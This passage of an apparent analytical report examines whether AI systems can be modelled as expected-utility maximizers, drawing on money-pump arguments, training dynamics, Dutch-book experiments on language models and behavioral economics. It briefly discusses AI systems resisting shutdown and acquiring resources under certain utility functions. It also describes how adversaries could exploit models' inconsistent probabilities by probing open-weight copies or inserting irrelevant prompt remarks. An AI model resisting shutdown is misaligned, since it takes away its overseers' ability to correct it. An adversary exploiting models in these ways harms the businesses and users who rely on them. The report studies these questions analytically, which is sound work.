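The other argument relies on outsiders who could exploit a system's errors. Bales reconstructs it for artificial general intelligence, meaning systems roughly as capable as people at scientific, economic, political and other cognitive tasks. An agent that violates any of the four axioms is open to a money pump, a series of trades that takes its money and gives it nothing in return. Developers will put enormous effort into making these systems competent, and a competent system will avoid such trades. So the systems will satisfy the axioms, and by the representation theorem they will behave as if they maximized expected utility. For this conclusion to be useful, it must also help us predict what they do. Bales rejects every part of the argument but thinks weaker versions can survive.

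Bales starts with continuity, for which Gustafsson found only something close to a money pump. An agent that violates continuity might give up a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some disaster, and still give it up if the risk were 0.1%, 0.00001%, or any smaller number. Each penny buys a little safety, so the agent isn't certain to lose, even if its choices look foolish. Bales adds that a swindler would find this hard to use. If the swindler promises an infinite benefit for £100, the agent has to consider whether he is lying and whether the £100 would do more for the same end elsewhere. A modeler can drop continuity and use a looser theory, or keep it as a simplification. Bales takes the second option seriously, which would make continuity a tractability assumption in Hindriks's sense.

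The claim that competition weeds out inconsistency also has a familiar counterexample in company boards. Suppose Alice prefers a share buyback to a merger and a merger to a new factory. Bob prefers the merger to the factory and the factory to the buyback, and Carol prefers the factory to the buyback and the buyback to the merger. Each director's preferences are consistent, but majorities prefer the merger to the factory, the factory to the buyback, and the buyback to the merger. Whoever sets the agenda could in principle lead the board through a series of votes back to the option it started with. Companies in highly competitive industries still let their boards vote, presumably because this rarely happens or because voting has other advantages.

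Bales gives reasons to expect the same of AI systems. Like the candidate with three contracts, an inconsistent system loses something only if it meets an exploiter who knows its preferences and has the means to take advantage of them. An exploiter can also lie, threaten or rely on better information, and satisfying the axioms doesn't protect against these. Effort spent on consistency could instead go into, say, understanding the stock market better, which might save the system more money. Bales also considers whether greater intelligence could make consistency harder. Many animals come close to satisfying axioms that people violate, perhaps because a creature that notices fewer distinctions has fewer preferences to keep consistent. He doesn't regard this as decisive.

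Some pressure toward coherence remains, but its strength is uncertain. Katja Grace argues for such pressure, against critics of the original argument, in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021). Bales expects the pressure to be strongest in situations that a system meets often and in dealings with people who could exploit it. If so, a modeler could use expected utility to model an AI system's routine negotiations with human buyers and still be wrong about its choices elsewhere.

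### A hotel, a lodge and a $20 fee

The philosopher Elliott Thornley, whom Bales discusses, argues that a system can violate completeness without risking a money pump. A travel agent program, for example, might have reserved a seaside hotel for its user. It prefers the hotel to the same hotel with a $20 fee, but has no preference between the hotel and a mountain lodge, or between the lodge and the hotel with the fee. If it ranked the hotel and the lodge as exactly equal, it would prefer the lodge to the hotel with the fee, so it isn't indifferent between them.

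Someone offers to exchange the hotel for the lodge, then offers the hotel back for $20. The program may accept both offers, which would leave it with the hotel but $20 worse off than if it had never traded. Thornley proposes that the program should never take an option it ranks below one it has already turned down. Because it has turned down the hotel without a fee, it refuses to buy the hotel back and keeps the lodge. The rule never makes the program act against a preference, because it has no preference between the lodge and the hotel with the fee.

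Thornley shows that this holds for any agent that has transitive strict preferences, knows what offers are coming, and reasons backward from the last one. Such an agent moves on to a later choice only if it could reach at least one result there that is no worse than what it is giving up, so it always has an acceptable option there. The professor with circular preferences, by contrast, really does prefer to pay at the last step, so a plan to refuse would require him to act against his preference. *Money-Pump Arguments* finds problems with escaping pumps by sticking to a plan in this way, but the travel program's rule only settles choices that its preferences leave open.

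No utility function over the three bookings fits this program. It may go either way between the hotel and the lodge, so the two would need the same number. The lodge and the hotel with the fee would also need the same number. The hotel would then have the same number with or without the fee, but the fee makes a difference to the program. Bales suspects that the pump against completeness works for his purposes, because he wants to describe how a system behaves, while Thornley is concerned with how it decides. A modeler could fit the program's behavior by assigning numbers to whole histories, including the offers it has turned down, but a function with that much freedom can fit any behavior.

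### A utility function for anything

In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, Rohin Shah proved that every AI system perfectly maximizes some utility function. Shah supposes that we know what a system would do after every possible history, and defines a utility function that gives 1 whenever the system does what it would in fact do and 0 whenever it does anything else. Over 100 steps the system scores 100, while a system that departs from this behavior at one step scores 99.

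Bales applies the same reasoning to a money pump. An agent pays a penny to exchange an apple for a banana, another to exchange the banana for a carrot, and a third to get the apple back. These trades need not violate transitivity, though they appear to. The agent may value a banana most at one o'clock, a carrot most at two and an apple most at three, in which case it got exactly what it wanted each time. Friedman worried that Machlup had turned marginal analysis into a tautology, and an expected-utility model is a tautology if it puts no limits on the utility function.

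Shah argued against inferring danger from intelligence. People worry about systems that pursue a goal and would resist being switched off because it would interfere with that goal. A system that maximizes some utility function need not behave this way, since a robot that only twitches also maximizes one.

One reply, *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, accepts Shah's proof but argues that he overlooked a useful distinction. On this view, a system should be modelled as a utility maximizer when that is the most accurate, quickest or shortest way to predict it. A program that predicts the twitching robot only needs to print "twitch" repeatedly. A program that simulates the world and calculates which movement would maximize the robot's utility function would be far longer and no more accurate. By contrast, someone could predict a chess program's next move by working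 through its code on paper, but it is much quicker to ask which move would help it win.

This is close to the standard Friedman set when he compared a formula with its rivals, and to the test of the booking agent against the rule "take the cheapest nonstop flight". But it makes the answer depend on who is predicting. Shah replied that many of his relatives find it easiest to think of their laptops as pursuing goals, and they needn't worry that the laptops will take over the world. Another commenter observed that one has to work out what the system does and compare it with what a maximizer would do to find out whether the utility model is the best predictor. By then, one could usually answer the question one cared about directly.

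Bales concludes that modelers must restrict the utility function before they look at behavior, and that the restrictions must be plausible for AI. They might assume that the function is simple, or infer its likely form from present methods of building AI. The choice of form can matter more than the axioms. A function that gives one point for each chess game won, anywhere and at any time, favors staying switched on and gathering resources, because both lead to more games. One that gives a point for winning today's game favors them much less. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) likewise call expected utility theory only weakly informative about AI behavior, and list mechanistic, economic and evolutionary analysis as alternatives.

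### What training pushes on

Training pushes a model toward behavior that its developers score highly. Suppose developers train a booking agent that either compares all the flights or takes the first on the list. For simplicity, let a single weight *w* determine the probability *p* that it compares them, with *p* = 1/(1 + e^−*w*). If comparing scores *a* on average and taking the first flight scores *b*, the average score is *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*. In the simplest method, the developers change *w* in proportion to the derivative of this average with respect to *w*, which is *p*(1 − *p*)(*a* − *b*).

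The formula shows which errors training will correct slowly. If *a* and *b* are nearly equal, the push is weak, so an error that barely lowers the score will last. The value of *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.25 if the agent compares flights half of the time but about 0.01 if it does so once in 100 bookings, which makes the push 25 times weaker. An agent that never compares flights never gets the higher score, so it doesn't change. Selection among firms has the same limit. A situation that comes up once in 1,000 practice tasks also contributes a thousandth as much to the total push as one that comes up every time.

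In a real network, each weight affects the model's behavior on many tasks, so training on flights may improve or worsen how the model chooses hotels. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (2025) suggests that further training need not make a model more consistent. It tested ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, which generally satisfied transitivity. All the violations were in the Chat and Instruct versions, which Meta had trained further to hold conversations and follow instructions.

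Graders also commonly score each answer separately. If a model tells one user that the chance of rain is 70% and another that the chance of no rain is 40%, a grader who sees only one answer can't notice the contradiction. The grader can still score each forecast against the weather, and perfectly accurate forecasts would also be consistent. But the penalty for the remaining errors shrinks as forecasts improve, so the pressure toward consistency weakens before the model becomes fully consistent.

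Friedman's reasoning about the expert billiard player also applies to trained AI models. If a model has done well at thousands of coding exercises, we can expect it to solve similar ones, and we can predict its answers by asking what would pass the checks. But its record doesn't show that a single goal lies behind its answers, just as the billiard player's record doesn't show that he would play well on a sloping table or that he wants to win more than he wants to impress his friends. The model may have many habits that each helped on some of the exercises. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that researchers often describe faulty training as giving a system the wrong utility function, but that description assumes that training produces a utility function.

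Bales suggests in a note that systems might approximate maximizers in conditions like those of their training, because that is where developers apply pressure to correct errors. The evidence seems to support no stronger claim. This claim is a domain assumption, and a tester could identify the domain from the list of training tasks.

### Training compared with market selection

In some respects, training corrects errors better than a market does. A trained network keeps its weights exactly, so it has the persistence that Winter found missing in firms that act at random. A developer can also copy a whole network, but a firm's rivals can't copy everything it does. And training changes a system's behavior directly, without relying on bankruptcy to remove the firms that make errors.

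But a market and a training score can reward opposite behavior. If developers train an agent to bet on the coin that lands heads 60% of the time, and score it on its average wealth after ten tosses, the score will favor staking everything each time. This gives the highest average but almost always leaves the agent with nothing, and in a market it would soon have no money to bet with. The developers could fix this by scoring the logarithm of wealth instead, but they would have to think of it, whereas a gambler in a market loses money whether or not anyone has thought of a way to score the losses.

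Chance also affects training. The agent that stakes everything has a 55% chance of never winning all ten tosses in 100 practice runs. If it never does, a developer who trained on those runs would push the agent away from the behavior with the highest average score.

Market selection also acts on AI systems, since developers keep and improve the ones that succeed and customers pay for them. Bales includes both among the pressures toward competence. But customers choose a system for reasons such as price and manner, and its consistency may hardly affect their choice. Even when selection works, it can have bad results. In the economic model in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024), consumption falls to catastrophic levels in the only stable competitive equilibrium.

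### Does anyone exploit language models?

A Dutch book is a set of bets that is certain to lose money for whoever accepts it. It exploits inconsistent probabilities, as a money pump exploits inconsistent preferences. Andrews reports that Chadwick and colleagues (2025) found that language models could be directly exploited in both ways because they gave incoherent probabilities and ranked options intransitively. The finding does not show whether anyone profits from this vulnerability.

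Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured the size of the vulnerability. They gave 15 models a stock's returns over 60 trading days and asked how likely the next day's return was to fall in various ranges. They asked 14 questions for each stock and day, each in a separate session. They then treated the answers as prices for betting tickets and computed the largest profit a bettor could guarantee per dollar staked.

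In one unusually bad case, the model gave a 40% chance of a small fall in the stock, a 38.33% chance of a small rise, and an 81.67% chance of one or the other. If a $1 ticket on each outcome were priced at these probabilities, a bettor could buy the first two for 78.33 cents and sell the third for 81.67 cents. The payouts would cancel whatever the stock did, so he would keep 3.34 cents, or about 1.1 cents per dollar of face value across the three tickets.

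The average guaranteed profit was about 0.2 cents per dollar against GPT-OSS-120B and about 20 cents against Mistral Small 3.2. The models' accuracy differed much less, with average squared errors between 0.197 and 0.216. More consistent models tended to be more accurate, but a customer who compared only accuracy would see little difference between models that differed greatly in consistency. Competition over accuracy may therefore do little to reduce inconsistency.

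These profits are hypothetical. The models weren't trading, and Andrews and Sarkar use the profits only as a measure. All the questions were about stock returns, so the numbers may differ for other subjects. In their further experiments, mostly on GPT-OSS-120B, irrelevant remarks in the request could increase the guaranteed profit as much as tenfold. One remark was that the person's phone battery was at 70%, and another was that the person's gut feeling put the probability at around 70%. An adversary who can write to a model might therefore be able to create some of the inconsistency he wants to exploit.

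When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions in a single request, the inconsistency almost disappeared. Like the evidence on additional reasoning, this suggests that models can remove a contradiction when all of it is in their context. An adversary would prevent this by asking one question at a time.

Bales's conditions for exploitation are easier to meet with a language model than with a person. GPT-OSS-120B has open weights, so anyone can download it and run it privately. A trader could ask his own copy a million questions, look for contradictions, and use them against any business that relies on the same model. The dean had no copy of the candidate to test in this way. Bales mentions the related possibility that an adversary with access to an AI system's code might find it easier to exploit.

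Trading experiments are a good place to look for such losses. In PolyBench (2026), Pu Cheng, Juncheng Liu and Yunshen Long test how well language models forecast and trade with live data from prediction markets, where people bet on events. If a model offered to trade at the prices in the example above, the first trader to notice could take its money. Gode and Sunder's no-loss rule wouldn't prevent this, because each of the three trades is fair by the model's own estimates and the loss appears only when they are added together.

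An efficient market of AI agents in such an experiment would not show that the agents maximize anything, since Gode and Sunder's random traders were also enough for an efficient market. Some market experiments, such as the 2026 study of long-horizon prediction markets mentioned earlier, use language-model agents as the traders. If one model plays all the traders and overestimates the chance of some event, there is no trader with a better forecast to grow rich and correct the price.

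### Budgets, prices and copies

Omohundro and Bales compare AI with markets in general terms. The table extends the comparison to the five features that the economists' arguments rely on. Its entries are this report's own inferences from how training and deployment work.

| Market feature | In training | In deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Budgets | Partly. Developers limit the length of an answer or the number of steps, but waste within the limit costs nothing unless the score includes it. | Sometimes. A user can cap an agent's spending, which limits the damage from errors without making its choices consistent. |
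| Prices | Partly. The score acts like a price for each answer, but a contradiction between two answers is free if graders score them separately. | Partly. A purchase has a price. A bad piece of advice usually has none that the developer can see. |
| Loss and exit | Yes, for behavior that graders can score. Low-scoring behavior becomes rarer, and the system itself survives. | Weak. The user bears the loss. The model changes only if the developer learns of it and retrains, or loses influence if users leave. |
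| Someone who profits from errors | Only if developers build one, for example by scoring a model on the Dutch book it allows. | Possible wherever an agent can spend money. Sellers gain from any error, including ones that violate no axiom. |
| Many independent actors | Weak. Practice answers vary, but they all come from one set of weights. | Weak. Millions of conversations may run on a handful of models. |

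Andrews and Sarkar suggest scoring a model on a group of related answers together and penalizing it by the profit a counterparty could guarantee by betting against those answers. This requires no knowledge of how events turned out. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) also proposes bounded Dutch books as a training objective. Either method would use the losses a model could suffer from inconsistency to change its behavior during training. The penalty depends on the questions asked, though, so a model could still contradict itself on questions that nobody grouped together.

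The lack of independent actors is harder to remedy. Suppose 1,000 forecasters each have a typical error of 10 percentage points. If their errors are independent, the typical error of their average is 10/√1,000, or about 0.3 points. If the errors have a correlation of *r*, the typical error of the average is 10 × √(*r* + (1 − *r*)/1,000), so a correlation of 0.1 raises it to 3.2 points. If all the forecasters are copies of one model that make the same error, averaging doesn't help. GPT-OSS-120B is close to that extreme. Andrews and Sarkar asked it each question five times, and 95% of its answers were the same every time, so averaging them reduced the inconsistency only slightly.

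Even Becker's result about bread depends on households choosing separately, so that those who buy less outweigh the quarter who buy more after the price doubles. If all 1,000 households used copies of one shopping agent that picked the same random amount for everyone, there would be a one-in-four chance that the whole town bought more bread after the price doubled. An economist who had seen demand fall reliably among human shoppers could not detect this risk from any one household's purchases.

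## Testing the choices of people: the challenge from behavioral economics

Competition, exploitation and training may all push an agent toward consistency, but we have to observe its choices to find out how consistent it has become. Friedman dismissed Lester's questionnaires because they asked businessmen what they were thinking. From the late 1960s, psychologists ran tests that avoided this objection by offering people options, recording their choices, and checking those choices against the axioms of expected utility theory. Behavioral economics grew out of this work and has documented many patterns of choice that the theory rules out.

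### The Allais pattern

One of these patterns goes back to the pair of choices that Allais gave Savage in 1952. In 1979 the Israeli psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky reported how 72 people answered a version with smaller sums. The amounts are in Israeli pounds, and a typical family's net income was then about 3,000 a month.

| Question | Option | Share who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,400 for certain | 82% |
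| 1 | 33% chance of 2,500, 66% chance of 2,400, 1% chance of nothing | 18% |
| 2 | 34% chance of 2,400, otherwise nothing | 17% |
| 2 | 33% chance of 2,500, otherwise nothing | 83% |

Both popular answers are easy to understand. In question 1, an extra 100 hardly seems worth a 1% risk of getting nothing. In question 2, you will probably get nothing either way, and a 33% chance of winning feels much the same as a 34% chance, so the larger prize seems the better choice.

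Yet nobody who gives both popular answers can be maximizing expected utility. Let *u* be such a person's utility function, with *u*(0) = 0. Choosing the certain 2,400 in question 1 means that *u*(2,400) > 0.33 × *u*(2,500) + 0.66 × *u*(2,400). Subtracting 0.66 × *u*(2,400) from both sides leaves 0.34 × *u*(2,400) > 0.33 × *u*(2,500). But choosing the 33% chance of 2,500 in question 2 means that 0.33 × *u*(2,500) > 0.34 × *u*(2,400), which contradicts this. The proof doesn't depend on the shape of *u*, so it holds whether the person is cautious or reckless.

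These answers violate the independence axiom. Both options in question 1 include a 66% chance of 2,400. Replacing that with a 66% chance of nothing in both options gives question 2, and the axiom requires the ranking to stay the same.

Careless answers can't explain the pattern. Suppose everyone had consistent preferences and occasionally ticked the wrong box, equally often in both questions. Since 82% picked the certain 2,400, most people must prefer it, so most people should also have picked the 34% chance of 2,400 in question 2, but only 17% did.

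### Choosing a bet and pricing it

An economist could give up independence and still hold that people rank their options in some order. Experiments by the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic cast doubt on whether people have such a ranking. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), they had people choose between two bets and later name a price for each bet separately. The P bet had the higher probability of winning, and the $ bet had the larger prize. Many people who chose the P bet put a higher price on the $ bet, a pattern called a preference reversal. Someone who prefers the P bet should want at least as much money for it as for the $ bet, whatever her attitude to risk.

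Lichtenstein and Slovic thought the reversals came from the way people price a bet, starting with the amount they could win and adjusting it downward for the risk. If people adjust too little, they overprice the bet with the big prize. When they choose between two bets, they don't have to start from a sum of money, so the prize has less influence.

In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott published experiments openly designed to discredit this work as applied to economics. They listed 13 possible explanations for its results, including poor incentives, confused participants, and the suspicion that psychologists deceive the people they test. They recruited students from economics and political science classes. In one pair of bets, the P bet offered a 35/36 chance of winning $4 and a 1/36 chance of losing $1, while the $ bet offered an 11/36 chance of winning $16 and a 25/36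 chance of losing $1.50. Both are worth about $3.85 on average.

One group received a flat $7 for taking part. The other received a $7 credit and played one of their decisions for real, drawn at random at the end. To get honest prices, Grether and Plott asked each participant for the lowest price at which she would sell a bet, and then drew an offer at random. If the offer was at least her price, she received the offer. Otherwise, she played the bet. Asking $5 for a bet worth $4 to her would not raise the offer, and it would make her miss an offer of $4.50. Because people might still ask too much out of habit, as sellers do, another group instead stated the sum of money that would be exactly as good as the bet.

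The reversals persisted when participants played for money. In that group, participants who chose the P bet priced the $ bet higher about 70% of the time, compared with just over half of the time in the group paid a flat fee. Grether and Plott conceded that, given the results, no optimization of any kind seemed to lie behind even simple choices. They kept the theory anyway because they knew of no other that covered so many phenomena. Friedman had similarly asked critics to produce a rival that predicted better.

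Collins and James (2015) note that experimenters usually compare an either/or choice with this selling procedure. The reversals may therefore come from the prices rather than the preferences. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990) tested this by adding a third option, a sum of money for certain. Someone who prices the $ bet at $5 but would take $4 for certain instead of playing it has overpriced the bet. The study traced about two thirds of the reversals to overpricing the $ bet, and only about a tenth to circular preferences.

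So most of the people who reversed did so because their preferences changed with how the experimenter asked about them, not because they violated transitivity. The assumption that preferences stay the same however someone asks about them is so basic that von Neumann and Morgenstern did not list it. People who model AI systems make the same assumption when they treat a system's preferences as stable across prompts.

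### Prospect theory

Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper also proposed prospect theory as a replacement for expected utility. Like expected utility, prospect theory multiplies a number for each outcome by a number for its probability, but it defines both numbers differently.

The value function replaces utility. It applies to gains and losses from a reference point, usually what the person has now, instead of to total wealth. Tversky and Kahneman (1992) describe it as "concave for gains, convex for losses, and steeper for losses than for gains". Each extra dollar won therefore adds less than the one before, and each extra dollar lost hurts less than the one before, but losses matter more than gains of the same size. From their experiments, they estimated the value of a gain *x* as *x*^0.88 and the value of a loss of the same size as −2.25 × *x*^0.88. On these estimates, losing $100 hurts about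 as much as winning $250 pleases.

The weighting function replaces probabilities with decision weights. Tversky and Kahneman (1992) estimated it for gains as *w*(*p*) = *p*^0.61 / (*p*^0.61 + (1 − *p*)^0.61)^(1/0.61). This gives a 1% chance a weight of about 0.055 and a 99% chance a weight of about 0.912, so people treat unlikely events as likelier than they are and nearly certain events as less certain.

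With these functions, the theory predicts both popular answers, which together make up the Allais pattern. The last percentage point of probability, from 99% to 100%, adds almost 0.09 to the weight, while the step from 33% to 34% adds only about 0.005. The values of 2,400 and 2,500 are about 943 and 978. In the 1992 version of the theory, the weight of an outcome is the weight of the probability of doing at least that well minus the weight of the probability of doing better. The gamble in question 1 is worth 0.334 × 978 + (0.912 − 0.334) × 943, or about 870, which is less than the 943 of the certain sum. In question 2, the 33% chance of 2,500 is worth 0.334 × 978, or about 327, and the 34% chance of 2,400 is worth 0.339 × 943, or about 320.

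Prospect theory also predicts that people will answer the same question differently when it is described as a loss. In another 1979 experiment, Kahneman and Tversky told one group to imagine receiving 1,000 pounds. They could take another 500 for certain or toss a coin for another 1,000, and 84% took the 500. A second group imagined receiving 2,000. They could give back 500 for certain or toss a coin to decide whether to give back 1,000 or nothing, and 69% chose the coin. Both groups were choosing between ending up with 1,500 for certain and an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000. An expected-utility maximizer who cares only about what she ends up with would make the same choice in both cases.

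Overweighting small chances also explains why the same people buy both lottery tickets and insurance. Kahneman and Tversky found that 72% of respondents preferred a 1-in-1,000 chance of winning 5,000 to a certain gain of 5, and that 83% preferred a certain loss of 5 to a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 5,000.

Preference reversals are evidence against prospect theory too. The theory gives each bet a single value, so it predicts that a person will put the higher price on the bet she would choose, unless the reference point changes between choosing and pricing.

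### Higher stakes and more practice

Defenders of expected utility had good reason to doubt the early experiments. Kahneman and Tversky's respondents had answered hypothetical questions, and people may not think hard when nothing depends on the answer. But Grether and Plott had paid one of their groups according to its choices, and preference reversals were more common in that group. In 1999, Colin Camerer and Robin Hogarth reviewed 74 experiments that varied the size of payments. Higher pay often made people try harder, but Camerer and Hogarth knew of no replicated study in which higher pay alone eliminated violations of rational choice.

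Another reply is that participants in experiments are beginners. Plott later argued that people discover their preferences through practice and feedback, so their first answers to an unfamiliar question are often mistakes. Savage's second thoughts about his own answers to Allais fit this account. But in 1974, Slovic and Tversky gave people written arguments for and against Savage's position on Allais's questions, and most of those who had violated the axiom still did so afterward.

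Practice with money at stake had a stronger effect. In *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings* (Chu and Chu, 1990), the experimenters took money from participants whose prices contradicted their choices. Suppose a participant prefers the P bet to the $ bet but prices the P bet at $4 and the $ bet at $6. The experimenter sells her the $ bet for $6, exchanges it for the P bet, which she prefers, and buys the P bet back for $4. She ends with no bet and $2 less. According to *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2007), participants put through repeated losing trades soon learned to give answers that nobody could exploit. They also carried the lesson over to pairs of bets they had not seen before.

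Later experiments extended this result. Loomes and colleagues report that Todd Cherry, Thomas Crocker and Jason Shogren found in 2003 that the lesson even affected imaginary choices, including lotteries whose prize was an experience such as seeing a grizzly bear. In 2007, Cherry and Shogren found that explaining the trick with hypothetical examples was enough, without participants losing any money. In both studies, participants corrected themselves mainly by lowering their price for the $ bet.

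Loomes and colleagues doubt that this tells us much about ordinary life. Few people ever meet a trader who exploits their inconsistent preferences to take their money within minutes. The closest equivalent is a confidence trick, and people protect themselves from those with simple rules, such as ignoring offers at the door, rather than by making their preferences consistent. Professional traders do exploit mistaken prices, but most consumers notice this only through the prices they pay.

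### Dealers, mugs and auctions

The economist John List studied the effect of experience in a real market, where people trade sports cards. He tested for the endowment effect, a reluctance to exchange things one already owns. The steeper value function for losses implies this effect, because people feel the loss of what they give up more than the gain of what they receive.

Experimenters can test whether owning something changes people's preferences by randomly giving half of a group a coffee mug and the other half a chocolate bar of similar value, then offering each person the chance to swap. If ownership has no effect, about half should swap, whatever the group's tastes. For example, if 70% prefer mugs, then 30% of those given a mug will swap, as will 70% of those given chocolate, and the average is 50%. When List ran a test of this kind at a card show, only about one in five inexperienced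 consumers swapped, compared with roughly half of the dealers. The dealers had learned to trade cards and apparently carried the habit over to mugs and chocolate.

In *Neoclassical Theory Versus Prospect Theory*, List (2004) compared more than 375 people with different levels of market experience. List concluded that prospect theory adequately described inexperienced consumers, while those with intense market experience behaved largely as standard theory predicts. The learning was mainly in selling, as experienced traders became more willing to part with what they owned.

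Experience might not be the cause, because people who hate parting with their possessions are unlikely to become dealers. List (2011), in *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?*, therefore ran an experiment that gave people market experience they would not otherwise have had. He found that the experience alone could eliminate the gap between what people will pay for a good and what they will accept to give it up.

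But trading does not remove every anomaly. Loomes and colleagues had 175 people, in 33 groups, buy and sell a P bet and a $ bet in auctions over six rounds. Near the end, each person also chose directly between the two bets. In the first round, people on average asked £1.46 more to sell the $ bet than they would pay to buy it. By the sixth round, this gap had fallen to £0.53. Among the traders whose bids set the market price, it fell from £1.65 to £0.20.

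Reversals hardly declined. Of the 76 people who chose the P bet, 49 put a higher selling price on the $ bet in the first round, and 42 did in the sixth. Of the 99 who chose the $ bet, the number who put a higher selling price on the P bet rose from 10 to 19. In total, 59 people were inconsistent in the first round and 61 in the sixth. When Loomes and colleagues used buying prices instead, the total rose from 49 to 53.

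A bidder suffers from a mistake in an auction only if it leads to a bad trade. Suppose a lottery is worth £3 to a woman who bids £4 for it. If the price turns out to be £3.50, she overpays and has a reason to bid less next time. If the price is £2.50, she gets a bargain, and if it is £5, she buys nothing, so in both cases she doesn't learn that her bid was too high. She also can't tell from winning or losing that she values a $ bet too highly compared with a P bet, especially if the other bidders make the same mistake and their bids set the price.

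Loomes and colleagues suggest that the gap between buying and selling prices shrinks because much of it comes from misunderstanding the auction. People who are used to haggling may bid low and ask high until they find that they lose trades by doing so. Someone who understands the auction perfectly may still start from the size of the prize when deciding what a gamble is worth.

Their results also cast doubt on a 1996 finding by James Cox and Grether that reversals became less lopsided, and somewhat less common, when people priced bets in repeated auctions. The second-lowest asking price set the market price in those auctions, so the market price was lower than most people had asked. Participants adjusted their asking prices toward the market prices they had already seen. Because people are less sure what a $ bet is worth, copying the market price can lower their price for the $ bet more than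 their price for the P bet. Reversals then become rarer even though nobody has discovered a preference. To avoid this, Loomes and colleagues used the median bid or asking price as the market price, which does not pull most people in one direction.

Experienced traders also make other mistakes. Loomes and colleagues cite a 2003 study by Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec in which arbitrary numbers kept influencing people's prices in repeated markets. They also cite an earlier study by List in which some professional card dealers violated the rule that more is better.

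### Behavioral economics as an as-if model

Behavioral economists had criticized expected utility as unrealistic. In *As-If Behavioral Economics*, Berg and Gigerenzer (2010) asked whether prospect theory was any more realistic. A person who followed it literally would transform every probability and outcome of a lottery, multiply each transformed probability by its transformed outcome, add up the products, and repeat this for every other lottery before choosing the one with the highest total. Few people believe that anyone does this. Berg and Gigerenzer describe prospect theory as the latest stage of a repair program. Bernoulli lengthened the calculation by replacing money with utility, because people would not pay large sums for a gamble with an infinite average prize. Kahneman and Tversky lengthened it again by transforming the probabilities, after people's answers to Allais's questions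 violated expected utility.

Berg and Gigerenzer find the same habit in models of fairness. Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999 that people care about their own payoff, but lose some utility from having less than others and some from having more. Suppose a player is offered $2 while the other player keeps $8, and if she rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Rejecting gives her a utility of 0, and accepting gives her 2 − *a* × 6, where *a* is the weight she puts on having less. The model fits a rejection as long as *a* is more than 1/3. Berg and Gigerenzer object that inferring *a* from her rejection and then using *a* to explain the rejection is barely more than circular.

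The model is not circular if an economist fixes *a* and predicts something else. For example, a player with *a* = 0.5 should reject any offer of less than $2.50 and accept $3. Berg and Gigerenzer complain that economists seldom do this. They cite Ken Binmore and Avner Shaked's finding that Fehr and Schmidt used very different weights for different sets of data.

They make a similar point about prospect theory. With its five adjustable parameters fitted to 100 pairs of gambles, it matched the majority's choice in 99% of them. With the parameters that Tversky and Kahneman had estimated in 1992, it predicted only 75%. The priority heuristic, a simple rule with no adjustable parameters, predicted 85%. Someone who follows it first compares the worst outcomes of the two gambles. If they differ by at least a tenth of the largest prize, she takes the gamble with the better worst outcome. Otherwise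 she compares the chances of the worst outcomes, and if those differ by at least 10 percentage points, she takes the gamble with the smaller chance. If neither difference is large enough, she takes the gamble with the larger prize.

This rule gives the popular answer to both of Allais's questions. In question 1 the worst outcomes are 2,400 and nothing, so she takes the certain 2,400. In question 2 the worst outcome of both options is nothing, with nearly equal chances of 66% and 67%, so she chooses the option that could pay 2,500. However, Gigerenzer helped devise the rule, and others, including the psychologist Michael Birnbaum, later found gambles on which most people's choices contradict it.

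Berg and Gigerenzer would prefer economists to study how people actually reach their decisions. Gigerenzer's standard example of such a process model is a ballplayer catching a fly ball. On an as-if account, the player runs as if he had used the ball's speed, angle and spin to calculate where it will land. On Gigerenzer's account, he fixes his eyes on the falling ball and runs so that the angle of his gaze stays constant. If the ball is 30 meters above his eyes and 30 meters away horizontally, he is looking up at 45 degrees. If he keeps that angle, he will be 10 meters away when the ball is 10 meters up and one meter away when it is one meter up, so he ends up where the ball comes down.

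Both accounts predict that he catches the ball, but their other predictions differ. A player who had worked out the landing place could run straight there and wait, while one who relies on his gaze arrives only when the ball does. If the second player has to stand still, he may not be able to point to where the ball will land. Films show fielders arriving with the ball, as the process model predicts, though they often seem to let the angle of their gaze change in a regular way instead of holding it constant. A coach can also use the process model to predict when the player will fail, for example if he loses sight of the ball.

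The way people choose a house can also matter for prices. If a buyer weighs every feature against every other, a low enough price will always make a small house attractive to her. Berg and Gigerenzer point out that people often reject everything below a certain size without looking at the price. This saves a lot of work, since by their formula a full comparison of 50 houses with ten features each involves 12,250 trade-offs. A seller who believed the weighing model might keep cutting the price of a small house that such buyers have already ruled out.

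Ivan Moscati, a philosopher and historian of economics, defends as-if behavioral models in *Behavioural and heuristic models are as-if models too – and that's ok* (2024). He agrees that people can't carry out the calculations in prospect theory, consciously or unconsciously. But he argues that the same is true of the heuristics that critics recommend, and that economists are entitled to use models whose psychological mechanisms are not real. A 2008 study of the priority heuristic supports his claim about heuristics. Eric Johnson, Michael Schulte-Mecklenbeck and Martijn Willemsen recorded which figures people looked at while choosing between gambles, and found that people did not search as the heuristic implies.

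Moscati defends prospect theory against the objection that nobody thinks that way, but his defense doesn't rebut the evidence on its predictions. If economists may use prospect theory as an as-if model, they have to judge it by how well it predicts choices not used to set its parameters. The gaze model also holds up better against his argument than the priority heuristic does, because anyone with a camera can check whether a player runs the way the model describes.

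### Which failures count against a model

Friedman could have replied that his hypothesis concerned firms and market prices, not students choosing between imaginary lotteries. That is a fair reply for some predictions. Becker showed with his random shoppers that the demand for bread can fall when its price rises even if nobody maximizes anything, so the Allais pattern gives no reason to doubt that it will. But economists also use expected utility to predict how much insurance a household will buy or how it will invest its savings. Those predictions concern choices between a certain sum and a gamble, so the Allais pattern counts against the theory there.

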